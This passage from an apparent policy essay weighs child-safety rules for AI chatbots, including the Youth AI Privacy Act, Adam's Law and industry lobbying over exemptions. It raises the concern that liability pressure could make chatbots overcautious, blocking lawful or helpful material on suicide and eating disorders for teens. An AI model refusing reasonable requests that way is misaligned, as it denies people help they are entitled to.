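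EFF argues that age signals will lead developers to block lawful material to avoid liability, because they must act as if they know a user is a minor. That could well happen, and a regulator could check by asking operators to publish how often teen accounts get unusable answers to reasonable questions.

Child-safety groups want the law to make companies design safer products. The Center for Countering Digital Hate argues in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* that chatbots need their own rules because they remember conversations and simulate relationships. It supports the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit manipulative design. The privacy group EPIC also supports the bill, but its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that a Senate committee removed families' right to sue from the bill. Adam Raine's parents welcomed the Californian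 law as "a serious and much needed step forward".

Ambrose objects that broad duties of care will lead companies unsure of what counts as harm to block helpful material about suicide or eating disorders. A list of specific outputs, as in Adam's Law, reduces that uncertainty but may miss harms that nobody has thought of yet. The required risk assessment partly covers these harms, but the operator carries it out itself.

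Technology companies usually prefer that the duty fall on someone else. Meta has supported laws that make app stores verify ages, while Apple and Google opposed such laws in Texas and Utah. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to shape state chatbot bills to exempt some of their key products.

Some exemptions are reasonable. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about refunds doesn't need as elaborate a suicide protocol as a companion chatbot does. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* also warns that detailed design rules could prevent products from changing. But an exemption should depend on what a child can do with the product, not on what the company calls it. If an assistant inside a search engine can talk to a lonely 13-year-old for two hours every night, its maker should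 have the same duties as the maker of a stand-alone chatbot.
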